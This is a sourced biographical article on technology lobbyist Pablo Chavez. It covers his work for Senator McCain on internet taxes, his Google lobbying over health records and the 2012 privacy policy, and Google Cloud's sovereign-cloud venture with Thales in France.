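# Pablo Chavez: career in the US Senate, at Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft, and at the Center for a New American Security

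## Education, law practice and Senate staff work, to 2007

Pablo Chavez is an American lawyer and technology policy specialist. He advised Senator John McCain, an Arizona Republican, in the early 2000s, then spent about fifteen years representing Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft to governments. Since 2022 he has written about artificial intelligence and cloud computing (renting storage, processing and software over a network from a provider's data centres) as an outside fellow of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington defence and foreign policy think tank. Much of that writing concerns how far other countries should depend on American technology companies. Chavez used to run public policy for one of those companies, Google Cloud, which had a financial interest in the answer, so readers have good reason to consider what he argued earlier and for whom.

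The table below is based on his biography from the think tank CNAS, *Pablo Chavez*, with details from Roll Call's 2010 profile, *Google's Top Lobbyist Shows It's Hip to Be a Nerd*, and Bloomberg's 2018 news story, *Microsoft Lobbyist Chavez Heads to Google to Lead Cloud Policy*. The months for his Senate posts come from payroll records.

| Dates | Post | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| After 1997 | Lawyer | Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati |
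| Until 2001 | Two start-ups | Companies not named |
| 2003 to 2005 | Senior counsel, Republican staff | Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation |
| January 2005 to January 2007 | Chief counsel | Office of Senator John McCain |
| 2007 to 2014 | Public policy, latterly as senior director | Google |
| 2014 to 2018 | Vice president, global public policy and government affairs | LinkedIn |
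| After the 2016 takeover of LinkedIn, to 2018 | General manager, US public policy | Microsoft |
| 2018 to February 2022 | Vice president, global public policy and government relations | Google Cloud |
| Since 2022 | Adjunct senior fellow | CNAS |

The accounts differ slightly. Bloomberg reported that he was Google's senior director of public policy for seven years, roughly his whole first stay at the company. But Roll Call reported that he took over Google's Washington lobbying only in 2009, so he probably did not hold the senior title from the start. The LinkedIn and Microsoft rows overlap because CNAS dates the LinkedIn post to 2018, while Bloomberg reported that he ran LinkedIn's global policy and Microsoft's US policy at the same time after Microsoft took over LinkedIn.

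Chavez worked from 2007 to 2022 in corporate public policy, where staff deal with legislators and regulators for a company. Some of this work is lobbying, which means approaching lawmakers or officials to influence a law or decision on behalf of a paying client or employer. Much of the rest is internal, such as working out the company's position on a bill and telling product teams which rules are coming. According to CNAS, Chavez worked with Google Cloud's business, product and engineering leaders on policy strategy for its cloud products.

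An adjunct senior fellow is an outside expert affiliated with a think tank but not on its full-time staff. Adjuncts usually have other work, and Chavez has continued to work with companies since leaving Google. CNAS notes that he advises corporations on technology policy, and Meridian's *Pablo Chavez* lists him as founder and principal of a firm, Tech Policy Solutions Inc.

### Princeton, Stanford and two start-ups

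Chavez grew up in Arizona and earned a bachelor's degree in public and international affairs at Princeton in 1993. He told Roll Call that he wrote computer programs as a child, and that by the end of college he was using an early version of the internet and playing in a Multi-User Dungeon, an early kind of online role-playing game. He graduated from Stanford Law School in 1997 and went to work for Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati, a Silicon Valley law firm with many technology clients.

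Chavez then went into two start-ups. A 2010 Roll Call article likened this to joining a gold rush and said it paid off for a while, but Chavez told the reporter that "neither one quite worked out." He helped found the first company but could not afford to stay because he had law school debts. Amazon later bought it. The second went bankrupt in 2001, in the dot-com bust. He moved to Washington around that time; the Roll Call article dated the move to "about 10 years ago."

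That background was unusual on Capitol Hill. Roll Call reported that after Chavez joined the Commerce Committee staff in 2003, he quickly became known as one of the few aides who understood what the new devices and applications did in practice. The article's named source is David Cavicke, then Republican chief of staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, who had worked with Chavez in his Senate years and still called him for advice. Cavicke praised his grasp of the technology and said Chavez gave his view "without spin." Cavicke was a friendly source, speaking on the record about a lobbyist he still dealt with, but he had seen Chavez's work.

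### Counsel to a committee, then to a senator

LegiStorm's *Senate Commerce, Science and Transportation Committee*, a payroll list for April to September 2003, gives Chavez's title as "Senior Counsel, Republican." Several Democrats have the matching title, since committee lawyers work for one party or the other. (Pablo Carrillo, the Republicans' senior investigative counsel on the same list, is a different person.) Counsel prepare hearings, read bills line by line and negotiate wording with other senators' staff. Republicans held the majority, and the Congressional Directory's *Standing Committees of the Senate* (2003) lists McCain as chairman, so Chavez worked for the senator with the most say over the committee's agenda. Its subcommittees covered aviation, communications, consumer affairs and shipping, among other subjects.

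Chavez moved from the Commerce Committee staff to Senator John McCain's own office in January 2005. LegiStorm's *Former Sen. John McCain (R-Arizona)* first lists him as chief counsel on 3 January. A lawyer in that position serves one senator but covers more subjects than a committee lawyer, since a senator votes on every bill that reaches the floor. McCain gave up the Commerce chair to Ted Stevens of Alaska that month, and Lee Carosi Dunn, another Republican lawyer from the committee, joined his office on the same day as Chavez, which suggests that staff were following their senator. Richard Fontaine, who later became chief executive of CNAS, was already a legislative assistant in the office, though this is not evidence of how Chavez came to the think tank. LegiStorm lists Chavez on the payroll until 31 January 2007, and Google hired him the same year.

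Stanford Law School's *Pablo Chavez, JD ’97* lists the subjects he worked on in each post. He advised the committee on corporate governance, consumer protection, and internet regulation and taxation. In McCain's own office, he handled technology policy, financial services regulation and reform of CFIUS, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States. Neither Stanford nor CNAS credits him with a particular bill or amendment. McCain's positions on these subjects are therefore evidence of what Chavez was employed to support, but only weak evidence of his own views. He was paid to advance someone else's position for almost two decades, from 2003 to 2022, so the same caution applies to his corporate years.

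### The fight over internet taxes

McCain's position is easiest to follow on internet taxation. In 1998 Congress temporarily barred states and cities from taxing internet access, taxing an online purchase twice, or taxing online sales differently from other sales. The House passed a bill in 2003 to make the ban permanent. A Senate bill, S. 150, from George Allen, a Virginia Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, would have done the same. The old ban expired that November without a replacement.

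The states objected because they stood to lose money. Many taxed telephone service heavily, and calls were starting to move onto the internet. The National Governors Association could accept another temporary ban if it did no harm to state revenue and was clear about which services it covered. In April 2004 McCain announced a compromise that he presented as meeting the governors' terms. He told the Senate on 27 April that his version would run for four years and leave almost $20 billion of state and local telecommunications revenue untouched (Congressional Record, *Internet Tax Nondiscrimination Act*, 2004). He compared this with the governors' estimates of the damage from the other bills, which were $18 billion for the House bill and almost $12 billion for S. 150.

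Lamar Alexander, a Tennessee Republican and former governor, objected first to the definition of internet access, according to the Congressional Record (2004) for the same day. In 1998 the term had meant the connection between a customer and a provider such as AOL. McCain's text also covered taxes on the network capacity that providers themselves bought, and Alexander put the loss to states and cities at $500 million a year. He compared it to a law that banned taxes on hybrid cars and also exempted every supplier, back to the steelmaker.

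Taxes on telephone calls involved more money. McCain said his amendment left states free to tax calls made over the internet. Alexander had read the text overnight and disagreed. If he was right, the amendment would cost $3 billion to $10 billion a year, by the Congressional Budget Office's estimate. Alexander proposed one plain sentence to settle the point and suggested that "our staffs could meet" to work it out. Committee counsel were there to do this kind of work, though Alexander named no aide.

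The dispute over the figures reflected a disagreement about federalism. Alexander reminded his colleagues that Republicans had won Congress on a promise to stop passing costs down to the states. He argued that if Congress wanted to subsidise high-speed internet, it should pay for it. He also doubted that the industry needed the help, and preferred a Texas scheme that exempted only the first $25 of a customer's monthly bill.

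Wyden, who sided with McCain, replied that the 1998 wording was out of date because it left cable access untaxed while states could tax the same access over a telephone line (DSL). Alexander conceded the difference but thought that the courts, or his own rival bill, would deal with it. Wyden also recalled that state and local groups had forecast ruin in 1997, and that revenue then rose by $7 billion in the year after the first ban. Alexander answered that the first ban had been narrow. This is a good answer, because experience with a ban on taxing one small connection is weak evidence about a ban that covers the wholesale network and, possibly, telephone calls.

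Two days later the Senate passed the bill by 93 votes to 3. The sponsors' press release, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Approves 4-Year Extension of Ban on Unfair, Discriminatory Internet Taxes* (2004), sets out the terms. States could continue taxing internet calls to the extent that they worked like ordinary telephone service, which was close to what Alexander had asked for. States that already taxed access in 1998 could continue for four years, and those that had begun later could continue for two. McCain kept the ban's four-year length and its coverage of taxes on providers as well as on their customers. Congressional Research Service (2004) adds that the Senate ordered a study of the ban's effects on state and local governments and on the spread of broadband, so the dispute over revenue was still unresolved when senators voted.

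Alexander ended up supporting the deal. InternetNews' *Senate Brokers Internet Access Tax Deal* quoted him as saying that it balanced "federalism and free markets," and his Democratic ally Tom Carper of Delaware called it imperfect but a big victory for the states. OMB Watch, a group that monitored federal budgets and regulation, was more critical. Its note *Senate Votes to Continue Internet Tax Ban* (2004) complained that senators had acted under heavy pressure from the telecommunications industry, and that the industry would benefit instead of consumers. McCain had called the bill "pro-consumer." Which view was closer to the truth depends on how much of the saving providers passed on to their customers. The bill became law in December 2004 and extended the ban to 1 November 2007.

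McCain, Chavez's chairman, wanted national rules that kept state and local governments from taxing a growing industry, and he was prepared to bargain over the details to get them. Internet companies wanted much the same, so a lawyer who moved from McCain's staff to Google had to change little in his position on this subject.

### Network neutrality, spyware and foreign investment

McCain opposed a network neutrality law, which would have required the companies that carry internet traffic to treat all of it alike, without charging some websites for faster delivery. According to eWeek's *John McCain*, a survey of his record on technology, he voted in 2006 against a neutrality amendment to a large telecommunications bill. He later said that government should stay out unless there was an unmistakable restraint of competition. Supporters of the amendment, including Google, answered that most households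 had a choice of only one or two broadband companies, so websites and their users could not rely on competition to protect them. Chavez was McCain's chief counsel at the time of the vote, and within about a year he was working for Google.

Spyware, software that gathers information from a computer without its owner's knowledge, was a consumer protection issue. The Senate Commerce Committee lists a hearing on it in the 2003–2004 Congress, while Chavez was on the staff. Legislators had to define spyware in a way that covered hidden monitoring programs but not ordinary software that also reports back to its maker, for instance to fetch updates. This was the same kind of drafting problem as defining internet access in the tax bill, and it required someone who knew what the programs did.

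CFIUS is a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for national security risks. Few people outside the field had heard of it before 2006, when it cleared a deal that gave Dubai Ports World, a company owned by the government of Dubai, control of terminals at several American ports. Members of both parties objected strongly, and the company agreed to sell the terminals. Reformers wanted longer investigations, especially of buyers owned by foreign governments, and more reporting to Congress. Business groups and the Bush administration worried that a slower and more political process would drive investors away.

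Stanford and CNAS both list CFIUS reform among the subjects Chavez handled in the Senate, but neither describes the advice he gave. Of his Senate work, it is the closest to what he writes about today. In 2006 Americans were asking whether a foreign owner could be trusted with something the country relied on, and European governments later asked the same about American cloud providers. Congress passed its reform of CFIUS in July 2007, about six months after Chavez left McCain's office.

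## Representing Google in Washington, 2007 to 2014

Google opened its Washington lobbying office in about 2005, and Chavez joined it two years later. The company had just parted with its top Republican lobbyist, Jamie Brown. An unnamed Washington source told Roll Call that Alan Davidson, who ran the office, wanted someone who had strong Republican ties and experience in Congress, and who would enjoy learning Google's issues and explaining them to lawmakers. The source said Brown preferred Washington's usual ways of doing things. Chavez, a Silicon Valley lawyer who had just left Senator McCain's staff, suited Davidson better.

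His first title was senior policy counsel, and some of the work was ordinary business lobbying. In *Small businesses finding success online*, Chavez (2008) described three business owners, including a seller of hunting-dog supplies, who had told a House subcommittee how online advertising helped them. Small firms made more sympathetic witnesses than Google, which sold the advertising. The same month, he and a colleague argued on the company's policy blog for more H-1B visas, which allow American employers to hire skilled foreigners. Google had applied for 300 that year and lost 90 of them in the lottery.

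In 2009, when Davidson took over policy for the Americas, Google put Chavez in charge of its Washington team of about half a dozen lobbyists. He was signing letters as director of public policy by June 2010 and as director of public policy and government affairs by September 2013. Bloomberg later gave his title as senior director.

The office he took over had a poor reputation. A lobbyist for another technology interest told Roll Call that Google's people were notorious for not returning calls and for "pie-in-the-sky intellectualism," and that they acted as if members of Congress ought to know how clever the company was. The same lobbyist credited people like Chavez with changing this. The praise is weak evidence because it came from an anonymous colleague in a small trade, though the criticism is more believable.

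Google also spent less than its main rival, Microsoft. It reported $4.03 million of lobbying in 2009, against Microsoft's $6.72 million. Its political action committee had given candidates about $179,000 in the election cycle then under way, while Microsoft's had given $990,000. The lobbying gap was narrowing by 2010, when Google had spent $1.38 million so far that year and Microsoft $1.72 million. Chavez said he wanted his team to be assertive without "demonizing the other side." Roll Call's reporter noted that he gave few specifics about what Google wanted, and that his reputation for avoiding spin did not mean he was telling the whole story.

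### Medical records in the stimulus bill

A dispute from January 2009, before his promotion, illustrates the reporter's point. Congress was drafting an economic stimulus bill with about $20 billion for electronic medical records, and the draft banned the sale of patients' data. Consumer Watchdog, a California advocacy group, called on Google to end a "rumored lobbying effort" to weaken the ban. The group said Google reportedly wanted to sell patient information to advertisers through Google Health, its new service for storing medical records, but named no source.

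Chavez replied the same day in a blog post, *Consumer Watchdog wrong on medical records claim* (2009). He called the allegation "100 percent false and unfounded." He wrote that Google did not sell health data and opposed the sale of medical information by anyone else in health care. He added that the group could have learned this by asking.

Consumer Watchdog then wrote to Chavez and Robert Boorstin, Google's head of policy communications in Washington, asking the company to publish its positions on the bill. The group's evidence was still hearsay. A health news site had found two privacy advocates and a congressional aide who had heard that Google was contacting members' offices. But Google's lobbying report for the first quarter listed personal health records "in connection with" the stimulus bill. The group announced this in *U.S. Senate Records Reveal Google Inc. Lobbying Campaign On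 Personal Medical Records* and demanded an apology.

The filings list the subjects of lobbying but not the positions taken. The Register's *Google Lobs $880,000 At Health Record Lobby* treated the $880,000 in Google's report as spending on health records, but it was the company's total for all subjects that quarter. Google told the website that congressional staff had asked for its views, and repeated that it opposed selling health data. The Register's reporter was inclined to believe that, but still wanted to know what Google had lobbied for.

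Chavez had denied lobbying for one particular purpose, and Consumer Watchdog never produced evidence of that purpose. But his post did not reveal that Google was lobbying on the bill at all. The company had an obvious interest in the bill because the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, did not cover records that patients uploaded to Google Health. Consumer Watchdog suspected that Google wanted to keep those records exempt. Google could have settled the matter by publishing its position, but it did not.

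### The merged privacy policy of 2012

In 2010 Chavez wrote to Henry Waxman, Joe Barton and Ed Markey, three senior members of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, about the cars that photographed roads for Google's Street View. The cars had also recorded data passing over people's unsecured home Wi-Fi networks. Chavez said this was legal but added that "being lawful and being the right thing to do are two different things," eWeek reported. He also apologised for what he called a mistake, according to Next TV's *Google Says Data Collection Was a Mistake But Not Illegal*. Next TV's *Google Hears It From Hill Over Street View Revelations* reported that a 2012 Federal Communications Commission report had revealed that the collection was not inadvertent. It is unclear whether Chavez knew this in 2010. A federal appeals court rejected Google's main legal argument in 2013.

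The larger dispute began in January 2012, when Google announced that a single privacy policy would replace more than 60 separate ones on 1 March. The new policy also let Google combine what it learned about a person across its products. *It Shouldn't Take a Letter from Congress*, by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, explained that Google had previously kept YouTube data and search histories apart from its other services. Under the new policy, Google could use a signed-in user's search for recipes to recommend cooking videos on YouTube, which it could not do before.

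Google's recipe example was harmless, but EFF pointed out that search histories can also reveal a person's illnesses, religion or sexual orientation. Combined data also allowed more finely targeted advertising, the Los Angeles Times (2012) noted, and advertising brought in about 95% of Google's $37.9 billion revenue in 2011.

On 26 January, three Republican and five Democratic House members, including Waxman, Barton and Markey, wrote to Google's chief executive, Larry Page. *Stearns Expresses Concern with Impact of Google's New Policies on Consumer Privacy* (2012), from the office of Rep. Cliff Stearns, summarises their questions. They asked whether people could opt out of the sharing, altogether or product by product. They were particularly concerned about Android phone owners, who had to sign in to a Google account when they first activated the phone and so could not easily avoid the new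 policy by staying signed out.

Chavez answered in a letter, which was 13 pages long according to SlashGear's *Google Responds To US Congress Privacy Concerns*, and summarised his case on the company's blog. His post, *Changing our privacy policies, not our privacy controls* (Chavez, 2012), gave simplicity as the first reason for the change. Lawmakers and regulators had asked for clearer policies, he wrote, and the new one used 85% fewer words. The second reason was convenience for signed-in users. He said people could still search, watch videos and get directions without signing in, adjust their advertising preferences, and take their data elsewhere, and that Google would still not sell personal information to advertisers. In the letter, he added that the company would collect no new types of data and that existing opt-outs from personalised search and ads would still apply.

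Chavez was less direct on the members' main question, which was about sharing data between Google's products. The Register's *Google dings missive to lawmakers* quoted his reply that what mattered was whether users had "choices about how their data is collected and used." He also wrote that a privacy policy applies to everyone who uses the products, which is true of the policy but doesn't address the sharing. Users could turn off search history or tailored ads, but no single setting kept YouTube data separate from the rest of Google. Chavez suggested using separate accounts. EFF thought this workable but laborious, and advised people who tried it to use a different browser for each account.

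EFF nevertheless praised the letter for stating plainly that the old policies had stopped Google from combining YouTube and search data with data from other products. In its first announcement, Google had promised a "beautifully simple" experience without saying which restrictions it was removing. EFF complained that it had taken eight members of Congress to get a clear explanation.

Other critics objected to the change itself. John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog argued that Google had collected the information under one set of rules and was now applying another. Consumer Watchdog (2012) told the House subcommittee responsible for consumer protection that it wanted Google to ask each user's permission before merging any data. The group dismissed Google's assurances about user control because users would have no say in the merger of their data. It also complained that Google did not mention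 how useful the combined profiles would be for targeting ads. Google's promise not to sell data did not answer that complaint, because the company earned its money by showing ads to selected audiences and could do that without giving advertisers anyone's data.

Mary Bono Mack, the California Republican who chaired the subcommittee, invited Page to explain the policy. He sent Chavez and Mike Yang, a deputy general counsel, who answered questions for two hours in a closed meeting on 2 February. Bono Mack told reporters afterwards that their answers were not "very forthcoming," according to the Benton Institute's *Google isn't being 'forthcoming' with Congress on privacy*. A news summary in infoDOCKET's *Lawmakers* (2012) said that the two men had explained the privacy settings thoroughly, but that members wanted to know how hard it was for an ordinary person to control the sharing.

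The day before the meeting, Simpson (2012) had urged the subcommittee to question both men in public. He found it ironic that a company devoted to making information accessible would give a secret briefing. When privacy groups heard of a second private session, planned for 27 February, they protested again in a letter, published as the Consumer Federation of America's *Privacy Groups Urge Bono-Mack to Hold a Hearing with Google* (2012). Bono Mack deserved some of this criticism, since she could have called a public hearing.

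### What regulators and courts decided

The first legal test in the United States concerned a settlement Google made with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2011, after complaints about Google's Buzz social network. Critics said the settlement required Google to get users' consent before using their information in new ways. JURIST's *Google defends privacy policy in response to concerns from US lawmakers* reported that Chavez's letter promised the company would keep to the settlement. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington advocacy group, sued to make the FTC enforce the settlement.

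Judge Amy Berman Jackson dismissed the case a week before the policy took effect. In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Federal Trade Commission*, Jackson (2012) held that courts could not review the agency's decision whether to enforce the settlement. She took care not to endorse the policy, writing that EPIC and others had raised "serious concerns that may well be legitimate," according to Courthouse News. The FTC did not bring a case over the merger.

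Users also sued Google directly, and lost after three years. The judge dismissed their first complaint because they had not shown a concrete injury, which federal courts require of plaintiffs. By the end, only claims about Android app purchases remained, and Grewal (2015), in *In re Google, Inc. Privacy Policy Litigation*, dismissed those for the same reason. No American court found the merging of data unlawful, but none held a trial on it.

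European regulators ruled against Google on the merging of data itself. In November 2013, the Dutch data protection authority concluded that the merging broke Dutch law. It found that accepting general terms of service did not amount to unambiguous consent and that Google offered "at most, partial opportunities to opt out," according to Out-Law, a legal news service. Spain fined the company €900,000 that December. France fined it €150,000 in January 2014, which was the most the French regulator could impose for a first offence, according to EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The regulator found that Google had no legal basis for combining data across all its services, and a French court refused to suspend the decision, the media law blog Inforrm (2014) reported.

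Britain's regulator found the new policy too vague about how and why Google collected personal data, and Google signed a formal undertaking to improve it, according to WiredGov's *Google to change privacy policy after ICO investigation* (2015).

These decisions do not show that Chavez misled Congress. He was writing to American legislators, and the United States had no general privacy law like the European ones. The European findings concerned consent and explanation, not his promise about selling data. They did weaken his claim about simplicity, because the British regulator thought the new policy, though shorter, told people too little.

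The opt-out was his weakest point. Van Jaarsveldt reported for a Dutch news site that Google, facing a possible €15 million penalty from the Dutch authority, began asking people who opened new accounts for consent to combine their data. The authority gave Google until the end of 2015 to obtain consent from all its users. So when a regulator insisted, Google was able to offer the kind of choice that the House members had asked about in 2012. The Android problem lasted longer. In January 2019 the French regulator fined Google €50 million under newer European rules. The fine followed complaints that, according to the law firm Fieldfisher, focused on the account people needed to set up an Android phone.

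### Publishing surveillance requests

In 2013 Chavez argued for more openness, this time from the government. That June the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden had leaked documents about American surveillance, including some about data held by Google and other technology companies. Google wanted to publish how many national security requests it received, but secrecy rules prevented it from giving details.

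Chavez and Richard Salgado, who handled law enforcement requests at Google, announced in *A petition for greater transparency* (Salgado and Chavez, 2013) that the company had asked the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for permission to publish statistics on each type of request. These included requests under Section 702, which the government uses to obtain the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies, so the figures were of particular interest to foreign customers. They also asked the court to hold its hearing in public. Privacy groups had made a similar request about Google's own briefings the year before.

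Microsoft, Yahoo, Facebook and LinkedIn, which Chavez joined in 2014, brought similar cases. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of court cases, the government replied that the figures would help terrorist organisations. In January 2014 the Justice Department agreed to let the companies publish the numbers in broad ranges, and they withdrew their cases. The ranges gave the public more information than before, but less than the detailed count Google had requested.

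## LinkedIn, Microsoft and Google Cloud, 2014 to 2022

In 2014 Chavez left Google for LinkedIn and founded its public policy department, according to CNAS. He also started a programme of research and partnerships on the future of work. The subject suited LinkedIn, which holds data on its members' jobs and skills, and it was easier to discuss with officials than Google's use of personal data had been. *Pablo Chavez*, a biography from Access Partnership, a consultancy he advises, also credits him with steering LinkedIn through foreign governments' rules on what websites may publish, but it does not name a country or a dispute.

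After Microsoft bought LinkedIn in 2016, Chavez continued to run LinkedIn's policy research and civic engagement programmes alongside his new job at Microsoft, according to Stanford Law School's *Pablo Chavez, SLS ’97*. In April 2018 he told Microsoft that he was leaving. Google had rehired him to lead global public policy for its cloud business, Bloomberg reported, and LinkedIn gave his LinkedIn duties to Sue Duke in Dublin.

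### The Pentagon contract

When Chavez moved between Google and Microsoft, both were competing for a US Defense Department cloud contract known as JEDI (Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure). Amazon, IBM and Oracle wanted it too. The contract was worth up to $10 billion over as long as a decade, and the department planned to give all of it to one company.

Google dropped out on 8 October 2018, four days before the deadline for bids. According to Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*, a spokesperson said that Google could not be sure the work would fit its AI Principles, and that parts of the contract went beyond its government security certifications. Google had published the principles that June, after several employees quit over an earlier Pentagon contract connected with drones. The principles ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance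 that violates international norms.

The second reason may have mattered as much as the first. Firstpost reported that Google had only provisional approval to handle government data at the "moderate" security level, while Amazon and Microsoft had higher clearance. Google had also wanted the Pentagon to divide the work among several companies. Detrick (2018) noted in *Google Passes on a $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract* that some people wondered why the principles ruled out JEDI but not Dragonfly, a censored version of Google that the company was developing for China. It isn't clear what part Chavez played in the decision, which came about five months after news of his hiring.

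Microsoft won JEDI in 2019, but the Pentagon scrapped the contract in July 2021 after years of wrangling, as Nix and Capaccio (2021) reported. Google had wanted a divided contract. In December 2022, ten months after Chavez left the company, the Pentagon split a $9 billion replacement among Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, according to Copp and O'Brien (2022).

### Why governments worried about American clouds

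Chavez's team at Google Cloud worked in many countries on cybersecurity, AI and digital sovereignty, a state's aim of controlling the data, hardware and software it depends on. Cloud computing makes that control harder. A hospital or ministry that uses the cloud doesn't have to buy its own computers and can add capacity quickly, but the provider runs the machines and can in principle read the data or turn off the service.

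Few companies offered advanced cloud services worldwide, and most were American. In *Toward Digital Solidarity*, an essay he wrote after leaving Google, Chavez (2022) described European providers such as OVHcloud and Deutsche Telekom as much smaller than their American and Chinese rivals. The essay also explains the legal disputes that occupied his last years at Google.

The CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in 2018, gave American law enforcement explicit authority to make American technology companies hand over the contents of communications stored in their data centres abroad. American officials argued that they already had this power. In return, the act let friendly governments ask American companies for data directly instead of going through the US government. European critics, many of them still angry about the Snowden leaks, paid more attention to the power over data abroad. Some French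 policymakers concluded that data stored in Europe would be safe from the act only if it was kept off American software and infrastructure.

The EU's top court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, decided the Schrems II case in 2020. In Chavez's summary, it essentially held that American surveillance law did not adequately protect Europeans' privacy. Some people then argued that merely storing personal data with an American provider broke the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. This was a more serious threat to Google Cloud than the CLOUD Act, because it put ordinary business customers at legal risk as well as governments.

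Policymakers also worried about losing access altogether. They often discussed a scenario in which American sanctions against a third country forced providers to cut off European banks. The danger seemed more real after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the month Chavez left Google, and Western countries disconnected Russia from various digital services and from the SWIFT payment messaging system. Encryption, which can stop a provider from reading a customer's data, cannot prevent the provider from shutting off the service.

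### France's Trusted Cloud label

France tried to reduce these risks without giving up American technology. The French government's *Le Gouvernement annonce sa stratégie nationale pour le Cloud* (2021), published on 17 May, announced a "Trusted Cloud" label for services safe from cyberattacks and foreign laws. The strategy also allowed new companies to combine European shareholders with foreign technology under licence. Rosemain (2021) reported for Reuters that this acknowledged American superiority in the field, and contrasted it with European politicians' earlier calls for wholly homegrown services. Bruno Le Maire, the finance minister, compared the plan to France's use of American licences for nuclear power in the 1960s, according to Computable, a technology news site.

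Chavez described three conditions a provider had to meet to get the label. The first was a certificate called SecNumCloud from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency. ANSSI's checks are mainly a defence against intruders and cover, among other things, the physical security of data centres, their staff, access controls and encryption.

The provider also had to keep its servers in France, which SecNumCloud had not required. Their location alone would not have stopped American investigators from obtaining the data, since the CLOUD Act covers data that American companies hold abroad.

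The last condition, European ownership, was meant to deal with that problem. Any company selling cloud services to French public bodies, or to operators of vital services such as energy and transport, had to be European and European-owned. American courts address their orders to companies, so France wanted the data held by a company that American authorities could not easily command. In practice, Google and Microsoft needed French partners to sell to these customers.

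French cloud companies had expected stricter rules, and President Emmanuel Macron's opponents on the left and right said the strategy did too little to exclude foreigners. ANSSI then tightened SecNumCloud, requiring providers to keep customer and technical data in the EU and limiting foreign shareholdings. Forrester's *S3NS Summit Highlights Sovereignty And Trusted Cloud Progress* gives the limits as 24% for any one shareholder from outside the EU and 39% for all of them together. ANSSI's current version of the rules dates from 8 March 2022, just after Chavez's departure.

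### The Google–Thales venture

Google Cloud announced a partnership with Thales, a French defence and electronics group, on 6 October 2021 (Google Cloud, 2021), while Chavez was still its head of public policy. Microsoft had already announced a similar venture, called Bleu, with the French companies Orange and Capgemini.

Google and Thales designed their venture to meet the label's conditions. A new company under French law, majority-owned by Thales, would run the service and provide customer support in France. It would have its own servers and network there, separate from the rest of Google Cloud. Google would supply the technology.

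Thales would also manage the encryption keys and control who could log in. Encrypted data can be read only with the key, so if Google does not have the keys, it cannot give American investigators readable data, even under a court order. But programs usually have to decrypt data to work on it, so it also matters who operates the servers, and for that reason the partners did not rely on the keys alone.

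Google's software updates were another possible way in, so the partners agreed that Thales would test each one in an isolated system before customers received it. Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification* describes how the venture, now called S3NS, does this. S3NS diverts every update to a quarantine area that contains no customer data. Automated tools take the program files apart, check them against security criteria and compare the new version's behaviour with the old one's. Staff then decide whether to install the update. About five million components change each year and S3NS has nearly 200 employees, so it has to rely on the tools for most of this work. It can also read Google's source code, which cloud providers rarely allow.

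Access Partnership credits Chavez with leading Google Cloud's policy strategy on major products, infrastructure investments and business transactions. CNAS says more modestly that he "helped shape" that strategy. Neither biography mentions the Thales deal, and Google Cloud's announcement quotes its chief executive, Thomas Kurian, but does not mention Chavez. The deal concerned digital sovereignty, which his team worked on, but that does not establish that he negotiated or designed it.

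According to a written question to the government, published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, the partners were promoting the service prematurely to get customers to sign contracts for a temporary one. Google also had no data centres of its own in France, according to the question, and rented space from other American companies. S3NS received its SecNumCloud qualification on 17 December 2025, more than four years after the announcement. Thales' *S3NS announces SecNumCloud qualification for PREMI3NS, its trusted cloud offering* describes S3NS as fully under Thales's control and lists the electricity company EDF among its customers.

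S3NS has continued to grow in 2026. The taxi company G7 chose it to develop new AI services, according to Le Monde Informatique's *G7 choisit le cloud SecNumCloud de S3NS*. LeMagIT's *Cloud de confiance* (2026) reported that by December the American software company ServiceNow had joined SAP and OpenText in offering its products on S3NS. Thales and Google are also copying the model in Germany, where they aim to open a service to all customers by the end of the year, according to Aviation & Defence Universe (2026). Thales will own the German company outright, according to StorageNewsletter.

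French law now creates some of the demand. In *Choix d'un cloud souverain pour les entreprises publiques stratégiques*, Duby-Muller asked the government how it would reduce public bodies' dependence on foreign providers. The government replied in March 2026 that a 2024 law requires state bodies that put particularly sensitive data on an outside cloud to choose one that meets SecNumCloud's standards. The market was still small, however. In 2025, the government's central purchasing body bought €84 million of cloud services, including €22 million of qualified European services.

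S3NS also shares that market with French rivals. Boero (2026), in *Le géant français OVHcloud décroche la prestigieuse qualification SecNumCloud*, reported on 1 September that OVHcloud's new public cloud had qualified for SecNumCloud too, ten days after an order requiring the standard for sensitive state data took effect.

### Arguments over the partnerships

The providers argue that customers should not have to choose between good technology and control over their data. Victor Vuillard, the technical and security director of S3NS, says that American companies have led for fifteen years and spend so much on infrastructure that Europeans now find it very difficult to compete. Thales says that before S3NS, a cautious customer could pick a European service, often with fewer features, or an American one that might be subject to American law. S3NS offers more than twenty of Google's services,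 run by a French company. Guillaume Poupard, then head of ANSSI, made a similar argument when he welcomed the project in 2021, because he wanted French organisations to have as many compliant services to choose from as possible.

Recent evidence only partly supports the providers. In April 2026 the European Commission (2026) awarded four contracts for cloud services to EU institutions and rated the winners' sovereignty on a scale from 0 to 4. A group led by the Belgian company Proximus, which uses S3NS, reached level 2, the minimum for winning a contract. This meant its service complied with EU law without customers having to add protections for their data. The Commission concluded that foreign technology could qualify if European companies operated it under strict rules.

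The other three winners develop their own technology, and all reached level 3, which requires protection against disruption by suppliers outside the EU. So the Google–Thales design protects fairly well against the data access that the CLOUD Act made a concern, but less well against a cut-off. If the US government ordered Google to stop sending updates, S3NS could presumably keep running the software it had, but not indefinitely. The Commission also found that European providers were closing the technical gap, which weakens Vuillard's argument that they cannot easily catch up.

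French critics had objected to this dependence from the start. Tariq Krim, an entrepreneur who writes about digital sovereignty, attacked the 2021 strategy within weeks. He argued in *Lettre à ceux qui veulent faire tourner la France* that the licences would bring Google and Microsoft into the heart of the state. According to another parliamentary question published by the Assemblée nationale, S3NS and Bleu looked French but still depended on American technology.

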